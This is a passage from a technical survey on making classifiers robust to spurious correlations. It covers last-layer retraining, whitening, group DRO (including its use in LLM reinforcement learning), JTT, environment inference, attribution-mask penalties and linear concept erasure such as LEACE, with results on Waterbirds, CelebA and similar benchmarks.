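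DFR's success implies that an ERM network may already contain the intended feature, so correcting the network can take much less training than learning that feature again. On Waterbirds, this success is partly due to pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained from scratch on images with a digit in the top half and a harder object below. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of cases, a new last layer could recover the lower object almost as well as a network trained on that object alone. When the digit always matched, retraining the last layer still worked if the lower object was a handwritten digit or a garment, but not if it was a car or truck.

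Retraining only the last layer was also less effective at correcting a preference learned throughout the network. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, a standard ImageNet network followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Training a new last layer on images with their original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Whitening before fitting a linear probe

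If the intended feature is available, why does ordinary training give it so little weight in the last layer? Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, point to the scale of the features. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a network's features while the network stays fixed, as in DFR. Suppose the features vary along perpendicular directions with variances λ_k, and let v_k be the change in the logit when the input moves one standard deviation along direction k. The usual penalty on squared weights then equals

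Σ_k v_k²/λ_k,

so the same effect on the logit costs less along a direction with more variance. Max-margin classifiers have the same preference.

In the toy Waterbirds data with equal numbers of both kinds of bird, these variances equal the two eigenvalues given earlier, so the penalty for using the direction that lies mostly along the background is about thirty times smaller. With real photographs, a probe can classify most of them by background and fit the exceptions using features specific to each photograph.

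Whitening transforms the features so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated, which removes the advantage a feature gets from being larger. In one synthetic example, the spurious feature matched 90% of the labels and was five times as large as the intended one. For this case, the limiting formula of Holstege and colleagues implies that a classifier trained on whitened features relies on the intended feature about 46 times as much as on the spurious one.

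On Waterbirds, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Scaling each feature separately to variance 1 was worse than leaving the features alone, since it doesn't remove the correlations between them. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not statistically significant. Adding whitening to DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

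Whitening needs no group labels because it assumes that spurious features have high variance. The background in a photograph fits this assumption well, but a few negation words in a sentence may not, which could explain the result on MultiNLI. If the intended feature has the most variance, whitening removes an advantage that would have helped the model learn it.

### Groups in language-model training

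Two papers from 2026 apply the worst-group objective to language models, using groups that can be defined without annotating features. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how difficult they are for the model being trained. They track how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds and sort problems into bins by this rate. Problems move between bins as the model improves.

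Each bin's weight is the exponential of a running average of its recent loss, and problems in bins with higher weight have more influence on the update. The weight fades once the bin's loss falls, whereas in the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues it accumulates throughout training. A second method doesn't use these weights and instead gives some bins more attempts per problem, while keeping the average at four. The table shows the percentage chance that at least one of eight answers to a benchmark question is correct. The baseline, GRPO, is a common reinforcement learning method that treats all problems equally.

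| Qwen3 base model | GRPO | Weighted bins | More attempts for some bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may somewhat overstate performance. They are also averages over benchmark questions, not worst-group accuracies. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, weighting raised the worst group's single-attempt accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6%.

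Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, treat data sources, such as collections of code, mathematics or safety examples, as groups. At each step, their method trains on the source with the highest sum of estimated loss and an uncertainty bonus. The bonus grows while a source goes unused, because old loss measurements become less reliable as the model changes. The worst source changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning and 20 times in reinforcement learning. Zang and colleagues report better results on the worst source with negligible overhead.

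In both cases the groups are defined by difficulty or source, not by spurious features. If a model finds correct answers by a shortcut, those problems will fall into the easy bins and get less weight. Grouping by source has the same weakness as using text genres as environments in IRM, because a shortcut that works in every source doesn't raise the loss on any of them.

### What the annotations must contain

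Group DRO can correct a model's reliance on a spurious feature only if the groups separate the examples where the feature agrees with the label from those where it doesn't. The attribute that defines the groups can be approximate. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without gender labels and used "wearing lipstick" instead, along with four irrelevant attributes such as "eyeglasses". Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% over the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM.

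Someone also has to name the attribute before training. If Waterbirds is balanced by background, the model can still rely on anything else that predicts the species in every group, as the light might. Naming many attributes as a precaution soon produces too many groups. With a two-valued label, the five attributes in the lipstick experiment gave 64 groups, and each further yes-or-no attribute would double the number. Two more such attributes would split the 56 waterbirds on land into four groups averaging 14 each.

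Every group needs enough examples, though not necessarily in the main training set. DFR can work when the training data contain no exceptions, as long as the small balanced set has some. Group DRO can't protect a group with no training examples because it has no loss to measure for that group.

The validation data used to choose settings also need examples from rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a balanced validation set and warn that a skewed one would make tuning noisier. A validation set with a fifth of the photographs, in the training proportions, would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single mistake would have changed the measured accuracy for that group by about 7 percentage points.

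## Group robustness when few or no group labels exist

Few datasets have the group labels that group DRO needs. Some methods need group labels for only part of the training data, others need them only for a small validation set, and a few use none.

### Group labels for part of the training data

Worst-off DRO, the method of Lokhande and colleagues, uses the available group labels and the approximate share of each group in the whole dataset. It looks for the assignment of the remaining examples to groups that fits this information and gives the highest worst-group loss, then trains the model to reduce that loss. Suppose 100 photographs have no group label and ten of them must belong to a rare group. If the rare and common groups have equal weight, the method assigns the ten photographs with the highest losses to the rare group.

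If the true assignment of examples to groups is among those allowed, the true worst-group loss can't exceed the loss that the method minimizes. But this guarantee depends on each group's share of the data, which a trainer can estimate from the labelled examples if labels are missing at random. That is doubtful when people withhold sensitive information. The estimate is also imprecise for rare groups. With 480 labelled Waterbirds photographs, a tenth of the training set, the margin of error for the share of waterbirds on land is about 1 percentage point, against a true share of 1.2%.

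Other methods guess the missing labels. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes, trains a first model on a small labelled set to predict groups, then runs group DRO with the predicted groups. PG-DRO (Ghosal and Li, 2023) keeps the uncertainty in the predictions by giving each example a probability of belonging to each group. A bird on a muddy shore might count 60% towards the water group and 40% towards the land group. Lokhande and colleagues avoid such guesses because a predicted group can reveal or misstate a person's gender or age.

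### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), which uses no group labels in training, has four steps:

1. Train a model by ERM for a limited number of epochs, so that it doesn't memorize the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Repeat each example in the error set many times and keep one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new model by ERM on the enlarged dataset.

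The paper reports how much more common each Waterbirds group was in the error set than in the training data. We can reconstruct approximate counts from these figures. The last column assumes 50 copies of each error, the number Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) used to time JTT in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*.

| Group | Training photographs | In the error set | Count after repeating errors |
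|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,694 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 3,565 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 2,457 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 7,721 |

The error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they make up only 19% of it. Repeating the errors 50 times splits the landbirds almost evenly between backgrounds, but raises the share of waterbirds that are on land only from 5% to 24%. More copies wouldn't help much, because only 49 of the 185 waterbird errors are on land, so the share can't rise above 26%. To balance the waterbirds' backgrounds, about 63% of the waterbird errors would have to be on land with 50 copies, and at least half even with unlimited copies.

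Garg and colleagues give a formula for this purity. If the background matches the bird in a share ρ of the data, and the first model departs from the background in a share ε of cases, the share of errors with mismatched backgrounds is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95, exceptions make up 72% of the first model's errors when ε is 0.02, 50% when ε is 0.05 and 32% when ε is 0.10. They make up more than half only if the model's predictions agree with the background more often than the labels do. This gets harder as exceptions get rarer. With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, only a third of the errors are exceptions.

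JTT still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, so an impure error set can be useful. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the set, accuracy fell to 80.7%. They suggest that these photographs helped because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data. The removal may also have overcorrected, because with 50 copies it would leave 70% of the waterbirds on land. Replacing each error with a random photograph from the same group hardly changed the result, which therefore depends on how many examples of each group the set contains.

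The length of the first training run also matters. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well with 40 to 60 epochs and worse with far fewer or more.

### The assumption that spurious features come first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, studied when a network's early errors identify the examples that break a spurious correlation. They used a version of Colored MNIST in which 99% of the images of each digit had that digit's usual colour. A network trained to recognize the digit scored 50.3% on images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on such images. They then trained a network to recognize the colour instead. Its accuracy was 99.97%, so the digit, now the spurious feature, did almost no harm.

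In the harmful case, the loss on typical examples soon fell to near zero, while the loss on exceptions rose at first and fell later. In the harmless case, the two losses were almost the same throughout training. Early errors therefore reveal a spurious feature only if it is easier to learn than the intended one.

Learning from Failure (LfF) makes use of this by training two networks at once. The first has the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is between 0 and 1. The gradient equals the ordinary one multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the first network learns mainly from examples it already finds easy. The second network uses the ordinary loss but weights each example by

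ℓ₁ / (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the ordinary losses of the first and second networks. Suppose ℓ₂ is 0.5 for both a typical photograph and an exception, while ℓ₁ is 0.05 for the typical one and 3 for the exception. The weights are then 0.09 and 0.86.

On the digits, LfF raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. When the first network used the ordinary loss instead, accuracy was 49.9%, probably because that network also learned part of the intended feature.

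But examples can also be difficult because they are mislabelled, and networks tend to learn those late too. If 2% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, those 96 photographs would outnumber the 56 waterbirds on land, and both JTT and LfF would tend to give them extra weight. A rare group can also be easy to learn. Garg and colleagues compared methods on the task of separating digits below 5 from the rest, using a dataset with very few eights. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.9%, and JTT 92.2%.

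### Adversaries without groups

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) DRO works without a first model, minimizing at every step the average loss of the fraction of examples with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, the examples in that fraction kept changing, and waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of it. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) suggests that these changes are harmful. When the researchers recomputed JTT's error set every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50.

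P-DRO, which Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig proposed in 2021, instead limits the adversary by making it a generative model, such as a language model. This model learns to give more probability to the kinds of text on which the classifier has a high loss, while a constraint keeps it close to the training distribution. The classifier then trains with more weight on the examples that the generative model has made more probable. A generative model tends to give similar texts similar probabilities, so it can raise the weight of all reviews containing a certain phrase more easily than that of one mislabelled review. The designer doesn't have to define groups, but the choice of generative model determines which kinds of examples can gain weight together.

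### Inferring environments or clusters

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a biased model to create the environments that IRM requires. Their method, EIIL, starts with a fixed reference classifier, usually trained by ERM. EIIL gives each example a probability of belonging to each of two environments and adjusts these probabilities to maximize the IRMv1 penalty. A new model is then trained on the inferred environments with IRM or group DRO.

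Suppose the reference classifier for the original Colored MNIST uses only colour. The split that most violates invariance then puts all the examples where colour and label agree in one environment and the rest in the other. The rates at which colour and label agree in the two environments change from 90% and 80% to 100% and 0%, and the average penalty on the colour-only predictor rises from 0.0075 to about 1.1. Shape still agrees with 75% of the labels in both environments, so IRM can still use shape. Creager and colleagues found that the inferred environments gave better test accuracy than the original ones.

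The choice of penalty matters here. Splitting the data by label would violate the full invariance requirement just as much, and IRM would then have to reject every feature. But the IRMv1 penalty on the colour-only predictor is zero for that split, so maximizing the penalty avoids that split.

EIIL depends heavily on the reference classifier. If the classifier used only shape, the same procedure would split the data by whether shape agrees with the label. Colour would then agree with 85% of the labels in both environments, and IRM would keep colour and discard shape. Users therefore need a reason to think that ERM learned the spurious feature, since pooled data alone can't generally show which feature is spurious. When the reference classifier uses both features, EIIL may still help, as it did on Waterbirds, but the paper's guarantee no longer holds.

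GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for groups in an ERM network's internal features instead of its errors. It clusters those features, runs group DRO with the clusters as groups, and keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the worst cluster. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, GEORGE reached 95.7% on the dataset with few eights, where JTT did worse than ERM. On CelebA it reached only 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ERM, perhaps because blond men don't form a separate cluster. *ExMap*, which clusters attribution maps much as SpRAy does, reached 84.4%.

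### Group labels in the validation set

JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO use no group labels in training, but each has settings to choose, such as the number of epochs or the strength of regularization. Researchers usually choose the settings that give the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. *Just Train Twice* reports results when the settings are chosen by average validation accuracy instead. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

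| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | Waterbirds, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |

When tuned without group labels on the validation set, all three methods did worse than ERM tuned with those labels, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning by average accuracy usually selected weaker regularization and longer training, which let the networks fit the exceptions individually.

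The validation set can be small. JTT reached 86.9% accuracy on Waterbirds with 119 labelled photographs and 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with 993 labelled images. Labelling therefore takes modest effort, but someone still has to know which spurious feature to label.

### Latent groups and prototype environments

In 2026, Garg and colleagues introduced a method that builds a tree of classifiers without any group labels. After one to three epochs of training, correctly classified examples of each class go to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" one. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and the process can repeat. On Waterbirds, the hard branches for the two classes received 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land.

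The method uses accuracy on the worst of its own branches to decide when to stop. Across checkpoints, this measure's rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA, but only 0.43 on the dataset with few eights, where the rare group is easy.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers environments from prototypes, the average feature vectors of each class. Each example's margin is its cosine similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. The method splits the data at the median margin and trains with the IRMv1 and REx penalties, using the two halves as environments. It saves several checkpoints, fits a new last layer to each using validation data with group labels, as in DFR, and keeps the best combination.

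A median split can't isolate a rare group. The 240 Waterbirds photographs with mismatched backgrounds can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half, whereas EIIL's ideal split would put them in their own environment.

The next table arranges published worst-group accuracies by the group labels each method used. It includes XRM, which trains two networks on separate halves of the data and infers environments from the confident mistakes each makes on the other's half. The figures for *ExMap*, the tree and GEORGE come from Garg and colleagues, and the others from Wang and colleagues.

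| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, and validation set for tuning | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |
| Validation set, for fitting and tuning | ProME | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| | DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| | SSA | 89.0 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
| Validation set, for tuning only | JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| | EIIL | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
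| None | XRM with group DRO | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| | *ExMap* | 92.5 | 84.4 | – |
| | Tree of classifiers | 88.0 | 86.1 | – |
| | GEORGE | 76.2 | 53.7 | – |

Small differences in this table mean little, because most figures come from the methods' original papers, which used different protocols. For example, Garg and colleagues list 87.3% for EIIL on Waterbirds, 8.6 points above the figure here. "None" also needs a qualification for Waterbirds, because balancing its validation set required knowing the images' backgrounds. A method that tunes on this set benefits from that information even if it never reads a group label.

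ProME's clearest lead is on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, most of its accuracy seems to come from refitting the last layer. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage. Their worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the last layer was refitted and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The final accuracy was 90.7% without an invariance penalty and 90.3% with it. The source of the group-labelled data mattered far more. Refitting on the training set gave 73.8%, while refitting on the validation set gave 92.5%. On CelebA, whose smallest training group is much larger, the two results were within 2 points of each other.

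### When group annotations add little

Balancing the classes requires only the ordinary class labels, and *Just Train Twice* notes that it achieves about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO on CivilComments. It is therefore worth trying before paying for group annotations.

Annotations can also contain errors. In 2024, Stromberg and colleagues argued that group-balancing methods are sensitive to these errors and do little better than ERM when there are enough of them. Their alternative, RAD, doesn't use the annotations. It fits a heavily regularized classifier to a network's features, treats the examples that classifier gets wrong as the minority, and gives them more weight when training a new last layer. They report that when only 5% of the annotations were wrong, RAD beat annotation-based methods on several datasets.

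Even a few wrong background labels can matter in Waterbirds because so few of its waterbirds appear on land. If 5% of the background labels are wrong, about 53 waterbirds on water get the label "land", as many as the real waterbirds on land that keep it. Giving the two labelled groups equal weight would put about 75% of the waterbirds' total weight on birds on water, instead of half. In the JTT example above, the figure was 76%, without any background labels in the training data.

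## Training against features marked as irrelevant

Group labels are least useful when the training data has few or no exceptions to the spurious correlation. A supervisor who knows the spurious feature can instead mark it directly. The marked feature can be part of the input, such as the background pixels of a photograph, or a concept direction, which is a direction in a network's internal activations that tracks a human-readable property.

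### Penalizing the gradient under a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give each training example a mask A with a 1 for every input dimension that should not affect the prediction and a 0 elsewhere. They then add a term to the ordinary loss:

λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²,

where x_nd is dimension d of example n and p_nk is the predicted probability of class k. The gradient measures how much a small change in that dimension would change the output. They considered enlarging the gradients of relevant dimensions instead, but nobody knows in advance how large those should be.

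In the toy Waterbirds classifier, the inputs are (b, 2s) and the weights are w_b for the bird and w_s for the background. If the mask covers the background, the penalty for one photograph works out as

λ₁ (2p − 1)² w_s²,

where p is the predicted probability of "waterbird". Suppose every training photograph has a matching background. Ordinary training then pushes the weights in the direction (1, 2) indefinitely. With the penalty and λ₁ = 1, the best background weight is about 0.13 when the bird weight is 2, and about 0.02 when the bird weight is 4. The loss can therefore approach zero while the classifier stops using the background, although it has never seen an exception. Reweighting and group DRO can't achieve this without exceptions.

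The factor (2p − 1)² is zero when p is one half, so the model can also avoid the penalty by predicting one half. Ross and colleagues report that a very large λ₁ leaves a model no better than random guessing. They warn against choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy when the validation data contain the same spurious relation. Their rule is to raise λ₁ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equal in size, and setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference.

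They tested the method on small networks and data with planted shortcuts. In Decoy MNIST, each picture of a handwritten digit has a grey square in one corner, whose shade indicates the digit in training but is random in testing. Test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for pictures without squares. Training with masks over the squares raised accuracy back to that 96% level. Another dataset joined four measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set predicted the label. Average accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they masked the flower measurements in training, accuracy was almost the same with and without those measurements in the test data.

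Masking can work even when only a few examples have masks. In a third dataset, two rules each gave the correct label, one based on the corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. Without masks, the networks always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 1,000 examples, 5% of the data, made them learn the other rule, and 50 masked examples were enough if every training batch included some of them.

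When nobody can supply masks, Ross and colleagues train one model, mark the dimensions with its largest gradients as irrelevant, train a second model with a penalty on its gradients in those dimensions, and repeat. On Decoy MNIST, the second model matched the accuracy on pictures without squares, though the last model relied on the squares again in some cases. Someone still has to decide which of the models is right for good reasons.

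### Other attribution scores and corrections by a user

Gradients for individual pixels describe some features poorly. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) instead penalizes the contribution of a chosen group of features. Its method, CDEP, uses contextual decomposition to split the logits, layer by layer, into a part β that comes from the group and a remainder. It then adds λ|β − t| to the loss, where t is the contribution the group should have, usually zero. CDEP computes β in the ordinary forward pass, whereas a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient and more than doubles the memory needed.

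The comparison used Decoy MNIST and a version of MNIST in which each digit had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in testing. For the coloured digits, CDEP penalized the contribution of single pixels, because one pixel can show a colour but not a shape. Expected Gradients is another attribution method. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Data | No penalty | Input gradients | Expected Gradients | CDEP |
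|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square in a corner | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Coloured digits | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 31.0 |

All three penalties solve the first problem, where the spurious feature has its own place in the picture. In the colour problem, the spurious feature occupies the same pixels as shape, and only CDEP did better than chance (10%). Its accuracy of 31.0% is still far below what the network can achieve using shape, and Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the pictures to grey would solve the problem entirely.

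Their most realistic test used photographs of skin lesions. A coloured patch appeared in about half of the benign images and none of the cancerous ones. A program made the masks by splitting each image into segments and selecting those whose colour differed strongly from skin. The table gives results for test images without patches. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random cancerous lesion above a random benign one, and F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct.

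| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the images that have patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Leaving out the affected images gave more than half of CDEP's gain in F1. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues more generally that removing a known spurious feature from the data is simpler and more effective than penalizing it. Benign images outnumbered cancerous ones by more than eight to one, so losing half the benign ones did little harm. The result for input gradients may understate how well that method works, because memory limits kept the researchers from trying many settings.

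CDEP also improved accuracy on film-review sentences with planted words. When "he" and "she" indicated the sentiment in the training data, CDEP raised accuracy on test sentences containing those pronouns from 64.2% to 78.0%.

Marking a feature as irrelevant does not stop a model from using other features that carry the same information. In data on reoffending, an ordinary network wrongly flagged 47% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of white ones. Hiding race from the network only changed these rates to 44% and 23%, because the groups also differ in other ways, such as age. Rieger and colleagues then used CDEP in the opposite direction, encouraging the network to use race and its interactions with other features, and the rates fell to 39% and 20%.

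Interactive methods collect marks only where the model seems to need them. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), the model picks an example, predicts its label and shows an explanation. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the features that should not have mattered. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) uses the same loop and can apply the penalty of Ross and colleagues to the marks. The 2018 paper warns that explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training and suggests hiding them for the first few rounds. The loop also depends on attribution maps, which often fail to reveal features the user does not already suspect.

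### Better maps without better generalization

These methods assume that a model whose attribution map looks right will also generalize better. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this on chest X-rays. In the first task, the model had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital collection and 10% from another, and the test data reversed these shares. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In the second task, the model had to detect pneumonia, and disease was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken instead of with the hospital. This correlation was also reversed in the test data. The masks were boxes around the diseased areas.

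The researchers compared five ways of using the masks:

1. Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
2. ActDiff penalizes the distance between the network's internal representations of the original image and the shuffled one.
3. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two representations apart, and trains the first network to prevent it.
4. GradMask penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two logits outside the mask. In the toy classifier this gradient depends only on the background weight, so a model can't reduce the penalty by being unsure.
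5. The last method is the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

The overlap in the table is between the mask and an equal number of pixels with the largest input gradients. It is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
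| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On pneumonia, GradMask produced the best maps, but its AUC was no better than chance. ActDiff had the highest AUC, with maps slightly worse than those from ordinary training. On the heart task, the gains in AUC were small compared with the variation between runs.

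In a synthetic task, the two measures did rise together. The networks had to count crosses, but a square in one of two corners also indicated the answer. The square was separate from the crosses, so a mask could exclude it. But the direction of an X-ray affects the whole image, including the lungs, so a network can still detect it from the area inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues add that a network can learn filters from the area inside the mask that then respond to similar patterns outside it.

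The experiments used small datasets and large shifts, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions about other situations. They also chose the methods' hyperparameters on validation data in which the spurious relation was already reversed, so someone without such data might get worse results. Using a mask can also hurt performance when there is no spurious relation to correct. In that case, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia.

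Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) reported more favourable results in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. They guided image classifiers with bounding boxes, which take much less work to draw than exact masks, and tested the approach with as few as 1% of the images annotated. With a suitable loss, the models focused on the objects even though the boxes also contained background, and the guidance could improve generalization under distribution shift. This is compatible with the X-ray results, in which masks also helped several methods, but those results cast doubt on using the map to judge whether the training worked.

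### Penalizing overlap with a second classifier

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) uses a second network to produce the masks. One network learns to predict the label, and the other learns to predict the spurious feature, such as the background. For each image, Grad-CAM computes a heatmap for each network by summing the last convolutional layer's activation maps, each weighted by its average gradient. The training loss rises when the two heatmaps are similar, which pushes the label network away from the regions the other network uses to identify the background. Like group DRO, this method requires the value of the spurious feature for every training image.

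The table gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over three runs for two versions of eX2L. The first measures the similarity between heatmaps by their mean absolute difference, and the second by their cosine similarity. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs, whose breeds appear on different backgrounds in testing than in training.

| Data | ERM | Group DRO | eX2L, absolute difference | eX2L, cosine |
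|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 25.1 ± 2.5 | 63.8 ± 3.5 | 67.6 ± 1.4 | 66.2 ± 1.0 |
| Waterbirds | 23.7 ± 21.1 | 86.0 ± 1.2 | 87.5 ± 0.6 | 85.7 ± 0.7 |
| CelebA | 39.6 ± 2.6 | 84.1 ± 0.6 | 82.6 ± 2.0 | 84.1 ± 1.6 |
| Spawrious, easy | 84.1 ± 2.0 | 90.3 ± 1.0 | 88.1 ± 1.1 | 87.7 ± 1.0 |
| Spawrious, hard | 54.9 ± 2.5 | 54.4 ± 1.4 | 66.3 ± 8.7 | 64.3 ± 13.3 |

The only large gain over group DRO is on the hard version of Spawrious, where results also varied most between runs. That gain shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8 with ConvNeXt-Base, a stronger network than the ResNet-50 in the table.

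Much of eX2L's gain over ERM comes from sampling. Both eX2L and group DRO drew equally from all groups, while ERM sampled at random. In a preliminary test on Waterbirds, the cosine version of eX2L reached 85.7% worst-group validation accuracy with equal sampling and 18.1% with random sampling. Group DRO is therefore a fairer baseline than ERM, and it takes about half as long to train as eX2L.

The method also assumes that the label and the spurious feature appear in different parts of the image. In CelebA, hair is evidence for both hair colour and gender, and Medina and colleagues suggest that the stricter similarity measure penalizes this legitimate overlap. In Colored MNIST, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so it is unclear why separating the heatmaps should help. The 3.8-point gain over group DRO is about as large as group DRO's standard deviation.

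### Removing a direction from the activations

Features that share a location in an image may still be separate inside the network. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared the embedding of each composite with the sum of the embeddings of its object and background. The average cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.91 for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained on images with matching text, and between 0.63 and 0.75 for networks trained on labelled images. If a background adds roughly the same vector to any picture, subtracting that vector should remove the background and leave the object.

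Zaazou and Thomas first train the network to give a cut-out bird the same embedding on any background. A linear classifier then trained on the resulting features exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even when every bird in the classifier's own training photographs appeared on its usual background. However, the network had already been trained on birds against random backgrounds in the first stage, which requires masks to cut the birds out.

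The simplest way to remove a direction is projection. If h is a vector of activations and v is a direction of length 1, then h − (v·h)v has no component along v. Training a linear classifier to predict the concept from h gives v as the classifier's weights. Other directions may still predict the concept, so Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. INLP trains another classifier on what remains, removes its direction, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing.

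*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that does this in one step:

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations. The formula whitens the activations, uses the projection P to remove the part that covaries with the concept, and undoes the whitening. For a yes-or-no concept, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, this removes at most one direction. Among all linear maps with a constant shift that leave zero covariance with the concept, LEACE changes the activations least. It needs concept labels to fit the formula but not to apply it. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that steering a concept out of a model's activations is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have zero mean and are already white.

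### What linear removal guarantees

LEACE guarantees linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept can have a lower average loss on the fitting data, under any of the usual convex losses, than the best one that ignores the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, this means the average activation is the same with and without the concept.

The average activation can be the same with and without a concept while the concept remains easy to read. Suppose that, after removal, an activation u is 0 for every photograph with land in the background, and +1 or −1 equally often for those with water. Its average is zero for both, so the guarantee holds. But a later layer can use two ReLU units to compute max(0, u) + max(0, −u), which is 1 for water and 0 for land. Even a single threshold at 0.5 would classify 75% of the backgrounds correctly if both were equally common, because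 the guarantee concerns average loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about rankings. Later layers may also recover the concept from other positions in the text or image where nobody removed it.

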